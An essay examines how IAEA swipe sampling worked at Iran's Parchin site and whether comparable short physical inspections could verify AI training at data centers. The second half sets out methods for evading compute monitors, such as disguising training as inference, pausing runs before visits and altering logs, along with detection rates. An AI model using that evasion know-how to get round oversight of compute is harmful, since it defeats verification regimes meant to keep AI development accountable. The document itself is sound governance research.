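In an implosion weapon, explosives squeeze the nuclear core evenly from all sides. Engineers can develop most of the explosive system without a core.

Implosion weapons need detonators that fire at almost exactly the same moment. In an exploding bridgewire detonator, a surge of current vaporizes a thin wire, which sets off the explosive with very consistent timing. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the agency had information that Iran developed such detonators in 2002 and 2003, along with equipment that could fire several within a millionth of a second of each other.

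A detonation normally spreads outward from the point where it starts, but an implosion weapon requires a wave that closes inward. Designers can bend the wave with explosive lenses, which combine faster and slower explosives, or use a multipoint initiation system to set off the whole surface of the charge at nearly the same time. They can check the result without a nuclear core by running optical fibers to the inner surface of the explosive and recording the flashes as the wave arrives. The IAEA (2011) described information that Iran had run such a test with a hemispherical charge in 2003, and the agency later placed the test at Marivan.

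The next step is to compress a dummy core with explosives, which is called a hydrodynamic experiment because metal under that much pressure flows like a liquid. A substitute material, or surrogate, can replace the uranium, and X-ray flashes show whether the explosion compresses it evenly. Member states told the IAEA that Iran had made dummy cores from dense materials such as tungsten.

Computer modeling leaves no dust to sample. The IAEA concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

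Workshops can also make centrifuge parts without any uranium in the building. When Iran suspended enrichment in November 2004, the IAEA relied on an inventory of the essential components, raw materials and assembled rotors at the workshops Iran had declared, which it put under seals and cameras and checked periodically. This could not reveal a workshop that Iran had not declared.

| Work | Likely traces | Other uses |
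|---|---|---|
| Bridgewire detonators | Wire, explosive residue | Oil wells, conventional weapons |
| Multipoint initiation | Explosive residue | Conventional munitions |
| Compressing a tungsten core | Tungsten dust, explosive residue | Munitions research |
| Computer modeling | Files and papers | Reactor physics, conventional explosives |
| Making centrifuge parts | Metal shavings | Precision engineering |

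### Surrogates and contamination

Iran reportedly used non-nuclear substitutes partly to avoid contamination. According to the IAEA, Iran used lead oxide in place of a uranium compound while developing a way to make uranium metal, to keep uranium from contaminating the workplace. A member state told the agency that in about 2006 Iran began a four-year program to test a neutron source, and that some of the tests used non-nuclear material for the same reason.

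*New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2007 Iranian document that gives more detail on the neutron source. In one version, an explosion squeezes a uranium compound containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until some of the deuterium fuses and releases neutrons. The document proposes work on a titanium version to "avoid U pollution." Iran told the IAEA in 2015 that it had never worked on neutron sources of this kind, in theory or in practice.

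None of these reports shows that Iran was trying to defeat swipe sampling. Engineers with no inspectors to worry about might make the same choice, because uranium dust is toxic and a contaminated workshop is expensive to clean. Swipes would find less uranium in either case.

Surrogates make tests less accurate. In *Tungsten Use in Nuclear Weapon Simulation Tests* (2015), Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who had also worked on nuclear intelligence at the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, calls the idea of a tungsten core "junk science." He points out that tungsten is about as dense as uranium but otherwise very different. It melts at 3,422°C, too hot for any crucible, and is harder than most cutting tools, while uranium melts at 1,132°C and is fairly easy to cast and machine. Kelley argues that a state with a few kilograms of uranium would use that instead.

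His argument is persuasive for tests that need precise data on how uranium behaves, but weaker for early tests, where a program might accept poorer data to keep uranium off its site. If he is right, swipes should be more useful than the tungsten reports suggest, because serious compression tests would have to use uranium.

### The visits of 2005

In September 2005 the IAEA acknowledged that it had limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work without some link to nuclear material. Iran therefore allowed that year's visits to Parchin voluntarily. In January it let inspectors choose one of the four areas they had asked about and told them to keep the number of buildings small. They chose five buildings, moved around them freely and took samples, which showed no nuclear material. They also asked to see another area of Parchin.

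Iran admitted inspectors again on 1 November. Olli Heinonen, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, went with two other inspectors, according to Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005). They saw nothing unusual, and in February 2006 the IAEA reported that the samples had again shown no nuclear material.

Neither visit included the building the IAEA later suspected, which was outside the areas the agency had chosen from the satellite images it had at the time. Parchin covers about 40 square kilometers and has hundreds of buildings, so the clean samples from 2005 were good evidence about a few buildings but almost none about the rest.

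### The alleged chamber

The IAEA set out its suspicions about Parchin in November 2011. Member states had told it that Iran installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder could contain the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives, a capacity the agency considered suitable for hydrodynamic experiments. Its design matched a chamber in the publications of a foreign expert, whom Albright and colleagues identify as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Danilenko was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, and Iran says the work was on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions.

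The IAEA noted that using such a chamber, or surrogates, could keep nuclear material from contaminating the site. A chamber that worked well would also leave little in the surrounding building for inspectors to swipe.

In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin*, Kelley (2015) argued that Iran had never built the chamber. The alleged cylinder was 19 meters long and 4.6 meters across. Kelley estimated its steel would weigh about 200 metric tons and the surrounding concrete another 700, and thought nobody could have designed, built and installed all this between 1999 and 2000. He also saw no need for the chamber. Tests of multipoint initiation do not use uranium, and engineers can do most tests that do use it more cheaply outdoors or in a tunnel.

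### Three years of building work

The IAEA asked to visit the building in February 2012, and Iran refused. Over the next three and a half years the agency saw extensive work there in satellite images. Workers shrouded the main building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of it. The IAEA also saw that Iran had demolished five other buildings or structures and had scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

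Kelley read the early images differently in *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, published in January 2013 by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He could identify only one demolished outbuilding, and he thought the pink covering on two buildings was insulation. Bulldozers had worked on about 25 hectares but left the ground west of the main building largely untouched. Kelley thought this suggested construction, because a crew removing contamination would have cleared that side too.

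The untouched ground to the west is good evidence that Iran was not cleaning up an open-air test site. But if the tests took place inside a chamber, most of the contamination would have been indoors, and Iran would have had little reason to scrape that ground. The earth-moving elsewhere would then need another explanation, such as the new road that Kelley mentions.

The timing of the work counts against Iran more than the work itself. Even if it was an ordinary renovation, Iran could have let inspectors in before it started. Instead, it replaced the walls and roof of a building that the IAEA had just asked to see.

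### What the samples contained

In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a road map to settle questions about past weapons work. Inspectors and Iranian officials completed sampling at Parchin on 20 September. RFE/RL's *IAEA Says Iran Took Samples At Military Site* (2015) reports that Iranians took the swipes while the agency monitored them by video. The IAEA says it confirmed the location and kept custody of the samples. The larger problem was that little might be left in the building to find.

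Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, visited the building that day with the agency's head of safeguards. They saw no chamber or related equipment, but they noticed signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that appeared incomplete. Such a floor might mark where a heavy foundation had stood, but the IAEA did not draw that conclusion.

Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives (precursors). The IAEA detected no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated such long-term storage.

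The IAEA mentioned the uranium only in a footnote to its final assessment, where it wrote that two particles "appear to be chemically man-modified particles of natural uranium." The agency judged that so few particles, with that composition and shape, were not enough to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. Because the uranium was natural, analysts had to rely on the particles' elements and shape to judge whether they were man-modified, which probably explains the word "appear."

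### How the parties read the results

The IAEA concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building, but it did not say that Iran had tested anything with uranium there. It also said that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

Those two conclusions are in tension. If the work removed enough material to undermine the search for uranium, it could have removed chemical residues too, so their absence is only weak evidence against a chemical store. The final assessment also doesn't describe how the laboratories tested for explosives or give the smallest amount they could have detected. "Does not support" is a fair description of the result, but it is a much weaker claim than "contradicts."

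Iran's account can explain the samples only if the chemicals stayed in sealed containers or the renovation removed what leaked, and if the two particles came from somewhere else. None of this is far-fetched. A worker or a piece of equipment from one of Iran's uranium plants could have brought in the particles. But Iran did not make that argument. In June 2016 a government spokesman denied that anyone had found uranium at Parchin and cited the IAEA's 2005 findings, according to the advocacy site United with Israel. Those findings concerned other buildings.

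Solomon (2016), in *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work*, reported that Obama administration officials connected the particles to Iran's past weapons program and found them consistent with other evidence linking Parchin to it. The finding did not change the US view that Iran had halted the program in 2003. Natural uranium can stand in for bomb material in explosive tests, as iHLS's *Uranium Particles Could Suggest to Iranian Nuclear Program* notes, so the particles could have come from such tests. But Iran had handled natural uranium openly for years, and stray particles would probably be natural uranium too. Two such particles would therefore favor weapons work only slightly, and the officials' conclusion must have depended mainly on their other evidence.

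Heinonen, who had left the IAEA by then, also saw the particles as a possible sign of undeclared nuclear work, but he conceded in FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) that two particles could not definitively tie the building to such work. He mainly criticized the IAEA for not reporting that it had asked Iran about them or taken new samples, its usual next step after an inconclusive result.

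He was right on this point. More swipes from drains, vents and floor joints would probably have turned up other particles if the first ones were the remains of tests, and nothing if they were strays. Either result would have been more useful than the first one. But Iranian officials said there would be no second visit, and in 2018 Albright and colleagues could still find no report of one.

The journalist Gareth Porter drew the opposite conclusion from the same footnote. Truthout's *IAEA’s Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* presents his argument that no hydrodynamic tests took place at Parchin, because they would have used natural uranium metal, which sampling would have detected. He also answered the IAEA well by pointing out that drums of chemicals need not leave any residue.

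His argument about uranium depends on how much escaped from the chamber and how much of that remained after the renovation. One gram of uranium can form about 200 billion particles of 5 picograms each. If a millionth of that gram escaped and the renovation removed 99.99% of it, only about 20 particles would remain, and swipes might find one or two, or none. If 1% had escaped instead, about 200,000 would remain, and a careful team should have found many more than two.

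The samples therefore make careless or open testing with uranium unlikely, unless the cleanup was extraordinarily thorough. They do not rule out a few contained tests, or any number of tests without uranium. Rauf (2015), in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, says that a state that has used nuclear material at a site cannot be confident of removing every trace. But a cleanup might leave very few particles, so we cannot tell from this whether the two found at Parchin were left over from one.

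### The photographs in the archive

Porter and Kelley wrote before Israel seized the files of Iran's former weapons program in 2018. The files contain photographs of a large chamber inside a building that Iran called Taleghan 1. Albright and colleagues matched nine features, including doors, vents and an unusual concrete-faced bank of earth, either between the photographs and satellite images or between one photograph and another. The chamber stands slightly off the building's center line, and a satellite image from 2000 shows the same offset during construction. Another photograph shows a chamber under construction in a factory.

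Israel supplied the photographs, and Iran has called much of the evidence against it fake. But a forger would have had to match many small details of a building that Iran had since altered. If the photographs are genuine, Kelley was wrong that the chamber had never existed. He asked how Iran could have removed some 900 tons of steel and concrete without satellites detecting it. That question still needs an answer, and the shrouding of the building may be part of it.

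A safety report in the archive may explain why the swipes found so little. It describes a test in the chamber on 15 February 2003 with a "raw material" that the report calls "U" at one point. According to Albright and colleagues' summary, staff measured no radiation outside the chamber afterward. They washed the inside with the chamber's built-in shower, waited 24 hours and opened the door. Someone in protective gear then collected the solid waste and cleaned the chamber by hand.

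The staff took their own samples. The washing water contained more uranium than was normal for the chamber, and the solid waste contained much more, though both were within the US safety limits that the author used. The safety manager approved regular tests on condition that nobody used the shower, perhaps because the shower spread contamination.

If this account is accurate, most of the uranium ended up in the chamber, its waste tank and the solid waste. The chamber was gone by 2015, and there is no public record that inspectors sampled the tank or the waste. Finding two particles in the building would then be unsurprising, but it would be equally unsurprising if the tests used no uranium and someone had brought the particles in. The swipes therefore cannot confirm the safety report.

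### Could swipes detect explosives or tungsten?

At Parchin the agency looked for explosives as well as nuclear material. The wider search would have helped only if the residues had lasted and those from weapons work had differed from those left by routine work at an explosives factory.

Unlike uranium, explosives are molecules that can break down, and some last much longer than others. Sunlight and bacteria break down TNT, whereas RDX, another common military explosive, can persist in soil for years. Ammonium nitrate dissolves easily in water, and many solvents evaporate. A detonation destroys most of the explosive, leaving mainly soot and gases. A washed and refurbished building might therefore contain no detectable explosives, whether people had stored chemicals or set off charges in it.

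Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. RDX on the floor would have been equally consistent with Iran's account that the building stored explosives and the IAEA's account that it housed an explosives chamber. The IAEA would have needed more specific evidence, such as soot on old surfaces that the renovation had missed. Soot would have been hard to explain in a storage building, but it would have shown only that there had been an explosion or a fire.

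Tungsten lasts well because it is an element and does not break down, but it is harder to find. Kelley explains that the usual ways of locating uranium particles rely on radioactivity or fission, so they do not work for tungsten. Analysts would have to examine the dust particle by particle, which he says "borders on impossible." That seems too pessimistic, because tungsten is heavy enough to look bright in a scanning electron microscope, and crime laboratories already use automated microscopes to search for metal particles from gunshots. The search would still be slower than one for uranium and would probably miss more.

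The greater difficulty is that tungsten is common in cutting tools, welding electrodes and armor-piercing ammunition. Titanium and lead would reveal even less, since both have been widely used in paint. To make a tungsten result meaningful, inspectors would have to swipe similar buildings at Parchin for comparison. Finding far more tungsten in the suspect building than in the others would show that someone had worked with the metal there. But Iran could reply that it had been testing ammunition, and inspectors probably couldn't tell from the particles whether that was true.

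### Equipment, interviews, documents and purchases

Investigators have to learn about non-nuclear work mainly from equipment, people and documents. A combination of equipment can point to a specific purpose. High-speed cameras are widely used, but there are few reasons to place one around an explosives chamber with a flash X-ray machine and neutron detectors. Albright and colleagues describe photographs of neutron detectors beside the chamber at Taleghan 1. Ordinary explosives produce no neutrons, so conventional weapons work explains the detectors less easily than it explains the chamber.

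Inspectors can also check whether places described in disputed documents exist. In 2015 Iran showed the IAEA videos of three workshops that, according to the documents, had made parts for fitting a new warhead to a missile. The agency visited the two that were still operating and confirmed that they matched the descriptions. This showed that the documents described real workshops with the right capabilities, but not that the workshops had made the parts.

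Interviews can provide dates and motives that no sample contains. The IAEA confirmed Danilenko's stay in Iran in three separate ways, including an interview with him. In 2007 a member of the network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology told the agency that Iran had also received weapon design information. By 2015 the IAEA had found no sign of work in Iran that it could trace directly to such a design. Witnesses may lie or exaggerate, so such claims need support from other evidence.

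The largest body of evidence against Iran before 2018 was a set of documents that one IAEA member state supplied. It ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. The IAEA questioned that state about its sources and forensic checks, and compared the documents with information from more than ten other countries. Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organizations in the documents but called them forgeries. Agreement among the sources made the documents more credible, though outsiders cannot tell how much the countries relied on the same original informants.

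Purchases are useful evidence because a foreign seller may have its own records. The IAEA learned that people linked to the weapons program had tried to buy high-speed switches, cameras and neutron sources. Iran confirmed that it had asked about one camera but said that it wanted the camera for conventional work and never bought it. The agency also investigated attempts to buy beryllium, which can produce neutrons in some weapon designs when combined with polonium, and confirmed that the attempts had failed. Swipes could not have revealed these attempts because the beryllium never arrived.

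Ordinary uses also complicate this evidence. Iran said it had developed bridgewire detonators to prevent accidents, and gave the IAEA a list of five accidents. The agency found that they did not fit the dates or the detonator program. Iran later listed six more from the right period, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. Iran also said its oil and gas industry needed the detonators, which the IAEA accepted as consistent with industry practice. But Iran dated that need to about 2007, so the need could not explain work in 2002 and 2003. Investigators could weaken Iran's explanation by comparing dates, which they could not have done with only traces of explosive from a bench.

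From all this evidence, the IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. Albright and colleagues think the archive shows that Iran had gone further.

### The second building at Parchin

The archive also shows a smaller explosives chamber and a flash X-ray machine in a nearby building, Taleghan 2, which the IAEA had not visited. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* says the available evidence suggests that Iran removed both while altering the site. Israel bombed the building in October 2024.

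Iran then began rebuilding. In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* reported a possible new explosives chamber there. Israel bombed the site again in March 2026. By September Iran was rebuilding under a tarp that hid the work from satellites, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*.

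If inspectors reached Taleghan 2, they could still look for old uranium in the rubble and on any equipment they could trace. Swipes would be much less useful for judging the new building, because a laboratory for conventional explosives and one for weapon tests on surrogate materials could both produce samples with no uranium. Inspectors would need to see what instruments Iran had installed, examine the test records and talk to the people who worked there.

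## Could short physical measurements work at AI data centers?

Computing uses no nuclear material, and the suspected weapons work at Parchin may not have used any either. Researchers have still borrowed from nuclear inspections to design checks on AI data centers, the buildings where companies and governments run thousands of specialized chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the IAEA's tools one by one as possible models for these checks.

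Developers train an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it often runs on the same kinds of chip. Many proposed rules limit training and measure it by the number of arithmetic operations. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

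Most of this research concerns agreements that states might make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would halt dangerous advances in AI until developers could proceed safely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to verify such agreements. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of this work, governments would need to know where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting AI systems can do.

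On a short visit to a single site, inspectors could get a fairly good count of the advanced chips and see what they were running that day. They would learn very little about what the chips had run the month before unless the operator had been keeping reliable evidence of it.

### Counting the chips

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with a declared inventory, add up the site's computing capacity and look for signs of tampering. Their main precedent is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 inspections a year. New START inspectors mostly counted things, such as the warheads on a missile.

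Chips are easier to identify than warheads because manufacturers often burn a serial number into each one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips. If a data center declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sent 500 elsewhere, inspectors who ask for 45 have a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, they need to ask for about 230 to have the same chance. A host can steer inspectors by choosing which rooms they may swipe, but an operator cannot steer them away from missing chips when they choose the serial numbers at random.

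This method finds missing chips but not extra ones, because undeclared chips aren't on any list. To find extra chips, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests counting the chips in the server rooms and checking rooms that supposedly contain none. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

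Power and cooling equipment limits how many chips a site can run, and it is much harder to move than a server. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which each chip, with its share of the building's overhead, draws 1.1 kilowatts at full load. At that rate, 10,000 chips need about 11 megawatts. If inspectors found transformers and chillers for 22 megawatts at such a site, they would have reason to ask what the rest was for. The operator might reply that it kept backup equipment or planned to expand, and either could easily be true.

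Inspectors can also examine the network by tracing the cables and identifying the switches. Large training runs need very fast links because the chips constantly exchange results, while inference needs far less communication between chips. If fast links join thousands of chips, the site could train a large model, but the same chips could also be serving users. If there are no fast links, large-scale training there is unlikely for now, though the operator could add them later.

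### Telling training from inference

During training, a chip runs data through the model, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. During inference, it only does the first step. The speed of the weight update depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power during the update. A sensitive meter can detect this pattern without reading the model or the data.

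Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested short physical measurements on one Nvidia H200, a data-center chip. They clamped a current probe, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the chip's power cables. They recorded 930 five-second traces of training and inference with 17 AI models and of 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted traces from models it had not seen into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

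The researchers then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88%. Adding a check for the dip during the weight update raised the fourth's detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

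Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own sensors instead of an external probe. They read nine values, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Accuracy fell to 43–87% in the hardest disguised cases.

At a site with 10,000 chips all serving users, a 3% false-positive rate would produce about 300 false alarms. Repeating the reading might not help much, because a workload that resembles training once will probably do so again. Classifiers can also be less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. Those trained on data from one type of data-center chip were consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on data from consumer chips often fell below 50%.

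A more basic weakness of the built-in sensors is that the operator controls the software that reports their values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents tampering, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and software do not yet exist. An inspector's own probe avoids the problem if the operator cannot interfere with it.

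*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't depend on predicting how undeclared work might be disguised. Kimpson recorded an H200 GPU's current during declared work (inference and idling) and trained the detector to flag anything that looked different. All recordings in the study totaled 23.4 hours. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

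This method depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. A reference that contained training was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. Testing the monitor on a known sample of training exposes some, but not all, of these failures.

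None of these experiments was done at data-center scale. The two with external probes each used a single H200 chip, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a leading model has. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once. The probes also went around separate power cables, which many data-center chips do not have because they draw power through a shared circuit board.

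### Measuring a whole building

Inspectors could instead put one meter on the cable that supplies a rack or the whole building. During a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

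The best disguise tested escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a full day, the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

If each five-minute observation had an independent chance of catching a disguised run, an hour of observations would catch about 98% of those runs. The figure for a full day is lower, partly because its false-alarm limit is stricter and probably also because a disguise that works once tends to keep working. Inspectors should therefore not assume that a few hours of measurement is nearly as good as a day.

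The detector responds to a regular rhythm, so work other than training can also trigger it if its rhythm is similar. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested it on a real building.

| Study | What was measured | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, up to 8 chips at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
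| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current in one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data center | At least 96% of training runs caught, 1% false alarms | At least 27% caught in five minutes, at least 87% in a day |

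### Why yesterday's computing is hard to detect

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who visits on one random day of the year has about an 8% chance of arriving during the run.

The table shows the chance that at least one of several random visits falls within the run. This chance rises with the number of visits and falls with the number of chips, because using more chips makes the run shorter.

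| Random visits a year | 10,000 chips (29 days) | 100,000 chips (2.9 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 28% | 3% |
| 12 | 63% | 9% |
| 28 | 90% | 20% |

These figures assume that the run continues during the visit. With a little warning, an operator could save the run's progress, switch the chips to permitted work and resume after the inspectors left. Even the two hours' notice that the IAEA gives for some visits would probably be enough. If inspectors came every four weeks on a fixed schedule, at least one visit would fall within any 29-day run, but the operator would know when to pause.

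Disguising the run instead of pausing it would make the run longer. If the slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured applied here, it would last roughly 40 to 94 days instead of 29, and the chance that a single random visit fell during the run would rise to between 11% and 26%. An inspector who arrived during that time would still have to recognize the disguised run.

At Varamin, inspectors found processed uranium about 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings. An AI training run leaves no comparable trace. A chip computes by switching electrical charges, and nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, which the cooling system soon carries away. Unlike the isotopes in a uranium particle, that heat carries no record of the work that produced it. New data overwrites old data in the chip's memory, and swiping a server for samples would collect only ordinary dust.

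### Records that may remain

To learn about past work, inspectors would therefore depend mostly on records. Data centers normally log which jobs ran on which chips, and developers keep notes and intermediate versions of their models. These records can be very detailed, but the operator can delete or alter them. Inspectors could compare logs from different systems to look for contradictions, much as the IAEA compares a plant's accounts with the agency's own measurements.

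A file of model weights is good evidence that someone trained a model, but it doesn't show where or when. Its size doesn't show how much computing the training took, because that also depends on the amount of data. The file is also easy to remove. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Utility records are harder for an operator to falsify if an outside company supplies the electricity. At 11 megawatts, the 29-day run would use about 7.6 gigawatt-hours, which a utility would record. But a billing meter that records a total every few minutes or every hour could not capture the once-a-second rhythm of training, and serving users on the same chips could use as much electricity.

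Estimating the amount of computing from electricity use is also difficult, because the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing could be consistent with a power record. They expressed it as a share of all the computing of the declared type that the machine could have done in the same period.

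In the worst case, the limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the record could not rule out hidden work exceeding that capacity. This is possible because some types of arithmetic run faster than the declared type. One schedule of hidden work matched the expected energy use and amounted to at least 0.41 of capacity. If inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059.

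Even that would leave a large gap at the example site. If we take 4 × 10^14 operations a second as each chip's full capacity, the 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A 0.059 share of that total is about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly three-quarters of the 10^25 run, and a 0.41 share is about five such runs. So an annual electricity total is better at revealing a secret data center than at revealing a secret training run in a declared one.

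Physical wear might reveal that an operator used a server hall it claimed to have left idle, because fans and drives age with use and many drives record their hours of operation. Wear would not show whether the hall spent a year training models or serving users.

People who worked on an AI project may be a better source of information than physical measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes interviews and programs that protect and reward whistleblowers. It counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large project would be hard to keep secret. It also warns that secrecy could become easier as AI systems take over more of the work.

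### Creating the evidence in advance

An agreement could require operators to create lasting evidence as they work. Shavit suggests that each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should copy the model weights in the chip's memory at occasional random moments and log a hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from the hash.

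Developers would also keep a training transcript of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. They would give inspectors hashes of these records so that any later changes could be detected. On a visit, inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read their logs. For every hash of weights in a log, the developer would have to supply a transcript of the training that produced them.

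The inspectors would then test whether the transcript was genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they would recompute selected parts. They could start from one saved version of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data and check whether the result matched the next saved version. The match is rarely exact because of small differences in how chips calculate, so inspectors would have to allow some margin, which a dishonest developer might try to exploit. Shavit says that how to detect false transcripts reliably is an unsolved technical problem.

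If the system worked, it would greatly improve the odds in the 29-day example. Suppose the rules allowed runs of up to 5 × 10^24 operations. Only hashes from the second half of the run, about 14.5 days, would then prove a violation. Shavit assumes that each chip logs a hash about once every ten days, so a chip that took part in the run would have a 76% chance of logging at least one incriminating hash. Inspectors who examined two such chips would find an incriminating hash about 94% of the time, even if they came months later, as long as the logs survived.

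Inspectors would need to examine more chips if the run had used only part of the site. If it had used 10,000 of 100,000 chips, they would have to check about 30 at random for a 90% chance of finding an incriminating hash.

Shavit's own estimates are much higher because a developer might use about 300 chips for a year instead of 10,000 for a month. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year at an operator that has 100,000. To cover a world stock of 10 million chips of a more powerful type, they would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

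One practical obstacle is that operators already own hundreds of thousands of older chips without the necessary security features. Another is that a government with unlimited physical access to its chips might defeat their protections, although Shavit expects that this would usually cause damage that inspectors could see. Chips also do work such as climate modeling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from the work it should log, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

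Such logs are more like the IAEA's seals and cameras than like swipes. They can preserve evidence of past work, but only if the operator accepted the system before doing the work. Swipes can pick up traces left without the operator's agreement, such as the uranium particles at Varamin in Iran.

### Blind spots of swipes and data-center measurements

Environmental sampling and data-center measurements both have trouble establishing the purpose of activities that have legitimate uses. Natural uranium is common in civilian industry, but uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, so a particle can sometimes reveal a good deal about what the uranium was for. A power reading reveals less about what a model is for. Shavit points out that training a model for crime requires the same hardware as training one for a beneficial purpose. Baker and colleagues conclude that power readings are too coarse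 to check rules that ban particular kinds of AI development.

Training and inference can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and developers adjust its weights according to how good the answers were. Much of that work is inference, so an agreement would have to specify how to count it.

Small sites are hard to find, whether they hold centrifuges or AI servers. A centrifuge workshop can fit into an ordinary building, as Kalaye Electric did, and so can a modest group of servers. Satellites may detect the heat of a large data center, but an owner can hide one underground or disguise it as another kind of facility. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run across several sites, so power readings at one site might show only a small part of the run or miss it entirely. Inspectors who learned of a secret server room years later would probably find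 only cables and cooling pipes.

Removing equipment also takes away more of the evidence at a data center than at a nuclear site. When an operator removes a server, its serial numbers and logs go with it. The remaining racks and power supplies might show roughly how many chips the room once held, but not what those chips computed.

To limit such moves, Baker suggests that inspectors could watch the exits during a visit and that operators could be required to keep each newly delivered chip on site for a minimum period. A missing chip would then be harder to explain as a recent shipment. Cameras could cover the time between visits.

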